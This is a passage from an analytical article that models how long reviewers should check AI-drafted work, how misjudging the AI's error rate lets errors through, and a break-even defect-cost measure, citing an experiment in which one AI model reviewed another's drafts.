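When 10 percent of drafts are wrong, the best checking time is 12.3 minutes. When 1 percent are wrong, it is less than a minute. In both cases, the reviewer stops when 0.85 percent of the work still contains an error. According to the model, a better AI therefore makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate drops below that threshold. Making errors easier to find does improve accuracy. If κ fell from 5 minutes to 2.5, for example because every figure linked to its source, the threshold and the share of errors that reviewers miss would both halve.

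### Trusting the AI ten times too much

All this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose two reviewers check drafts that are wrong 10 percent of the time. One knows this, but the other believes the rate is 1 percent. Each spends the amount of time checking that would be best if their belief were correct.

| Average per draft | Believes 10% | Believes 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | 12.3 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
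| Repairing the errors found | 0.9 minutes | 0.2 minutes |
| Time on the clock | 13.3 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Errors that escape, per 100 drafts | 0.85 | 8.5 |
| Later cost of those errors | 5.1 minutes | 50.8 minutes |
| Total | 18.3 minutes | 51.8 minutes |

The trusting reviewer appears about 12 minutes faster on each draft but loses 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the errors. A company that scored drafts by how long reviewers spent fixing them would conclude that the trusting reviewer's AI was far better, even though both reviewers received drafts of the same quality.

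For a reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m, the general formula is:

minutes lost = κ × (m − 1 − ln m)

With m = 10 and κ = 5, the loss is 5 × (10 − 1 − 2.30), or 33.5 minutes. This applies only if the true error rate is above about 8.5 percent, which is ten times the threshold. If 5 percent of drafts are wrong, a reviewer who believes 0.5 percent are wrong checks nothing and loses 15.6 minutes. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes, so it is safer to overestimate.

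*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of clinicians who use AI to draft documents, found that they checked 70 percent of the drafted text on average. Clinicians who trusted the AI more checked less completely, and those who had seen it make errors checked more completely. The survey doesn't show whether the parts they skipped were safe to skip.

The exact numbers depend on several assumptions:

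- a draft has at most one error that matters
- the chance of finding it follows the exponential formula
- repairs don't introduce new errors
- the reviewer counts the later cost of a missed error as his or her own
- the reviewer decides on a checking time in advance and sticks to it

Whatever the shape of the curve, exponential or not, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate checks no longer than one who knows it, and lets at least as many errors through. The formula for the best checking time, however, holds only for the exponential curve. The share of errors that escape also stops being constant if the reviewer stops at the first error instead of finishing the allotted time. It then falls from 0.84 percent when 2 percent of drafts are wrong to 0.60 percent when 30 percent are.

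Two of the assumptions look doubtful for human reviewers. First, many never bear the consequences of the errors they miss. If a reviewer loses only 60 of the 600 minutes, the reviewer's threshold is 5 ÷ 50, or 10 percent, and skipping the check is rational even when one draft in ten is wrong. Second, the exponential formula implies that anyone will eventually find any error, but a doctor who doesn't think of ketoacidosis won't find it by rereading the message for another 15 minutes.

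### AI models as the reviewers

Lijo tested how trust affects AI models when they review another model's work, so the results are not direct evidence about people. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs containing nine figures, three for each of three companies, from quarterly reports filed after the models' training. Lijo changed one figure in some of the drafts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then reviewed each draft and could look up the true figures one line at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 600, so a full check counted as 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong.

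In the main test, 12 of the 40 drafts (30 percent) contained a planted wrong figure. The reviewer found all 12 when it knew the error rate. When Lijo told it that only 3 percent of the drafts were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft and missed nine of the errors, so 22.5 percent of the briefs still contained a wrong figure. The reviewer's choice made sense given what it had been told, because a 3 percent error rate implies an expected loss of 18 minutes, less than the 27 minutes for a full check. At the actual rate of 30 percent, the expected loss was 180 minutes.

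The harm came entirely from the reviewing model checking less. In every version of the test, it corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error. People are less reliable at that step. The Geneva students missed half the marked errors with the source in front of them. Warning the model to treat the drafter's record as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3 percent as unverified and then checked nothing.

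The model also predicts that checking increases gradually with the error rate. When told the true error rate, Lijo's reviewer did check more on average as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up either all nine lines or none. Nine lookups also showed for certain whether the work was correct, which is rarely possible with a report or a program. The experiment therefore supports the claim that misplaced trust makes reviewers faster and less accurate, at least for one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, but it doesn't support the formula for checking time.

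Lijo also found a case where reviewing was wasted effort. Before he planted any errors, Haiku had made none in 140 briefs. Having Sonnet check Haiku's drafts took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and neither method let an error through. With 140 clean briefs, there is 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 2.1 percent, which is under the 4.5 percent at which checking becomes worthwhile. To show that the rate is below the stricter threshold of 0.85 percent, someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

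### The break-even defect cost

Whether a faster but less accurate way of working is worthwhile depends on what an escaped defect costs, meaning an error still there at handover. Only the people who use the work know that. Lijo therefore proposes reporting the cost at which the decision changes:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra escaped defects per task

If a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through 3 extra defects per 100 tasks, it is worth using if the average extra defect takes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03), or ten hours, to deal with. A tool that is faster and lets through no more defects is worth using without this calculation.

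The consultants with GPT-4 alone saved 6.8 minutes and gave 13.9 more wrong answers per 100, so they broke even if correcting a wrong answer took about 49 minutes (6.8 ÷ 0.139). For those who also had the prompting guide, the break-even time was about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). Using the model on the brand case was therefore worthwhile only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong recommendation in less than about 50 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would accept that condition, and this doubt seems reasonable.

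This calculation uses the average time to fix a defect, so one defect can change the result. If two of the three extra defects take 5 minutes each to fix and the third takes 3,000, the average is about 1,000 minutes and the tool takes more time than it saves, even though most of its defects are trivial. The calculation also needs a group that works without the AI, which the medical experiments didn't have.

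It also needs a good audit, because auditors can miss the same well-hidden errors as everyone else. If they find only half of the defects in each group, the measured difference falls from 3 extra defects per 100 tasks to 1.5, and the break-even point doubles to 1,200 minutes of time lost per defect. A company that loses 900 minutes to each defect would then keep the tool, even though it saves 18 minutes per task and loses 27 to the extra defects.
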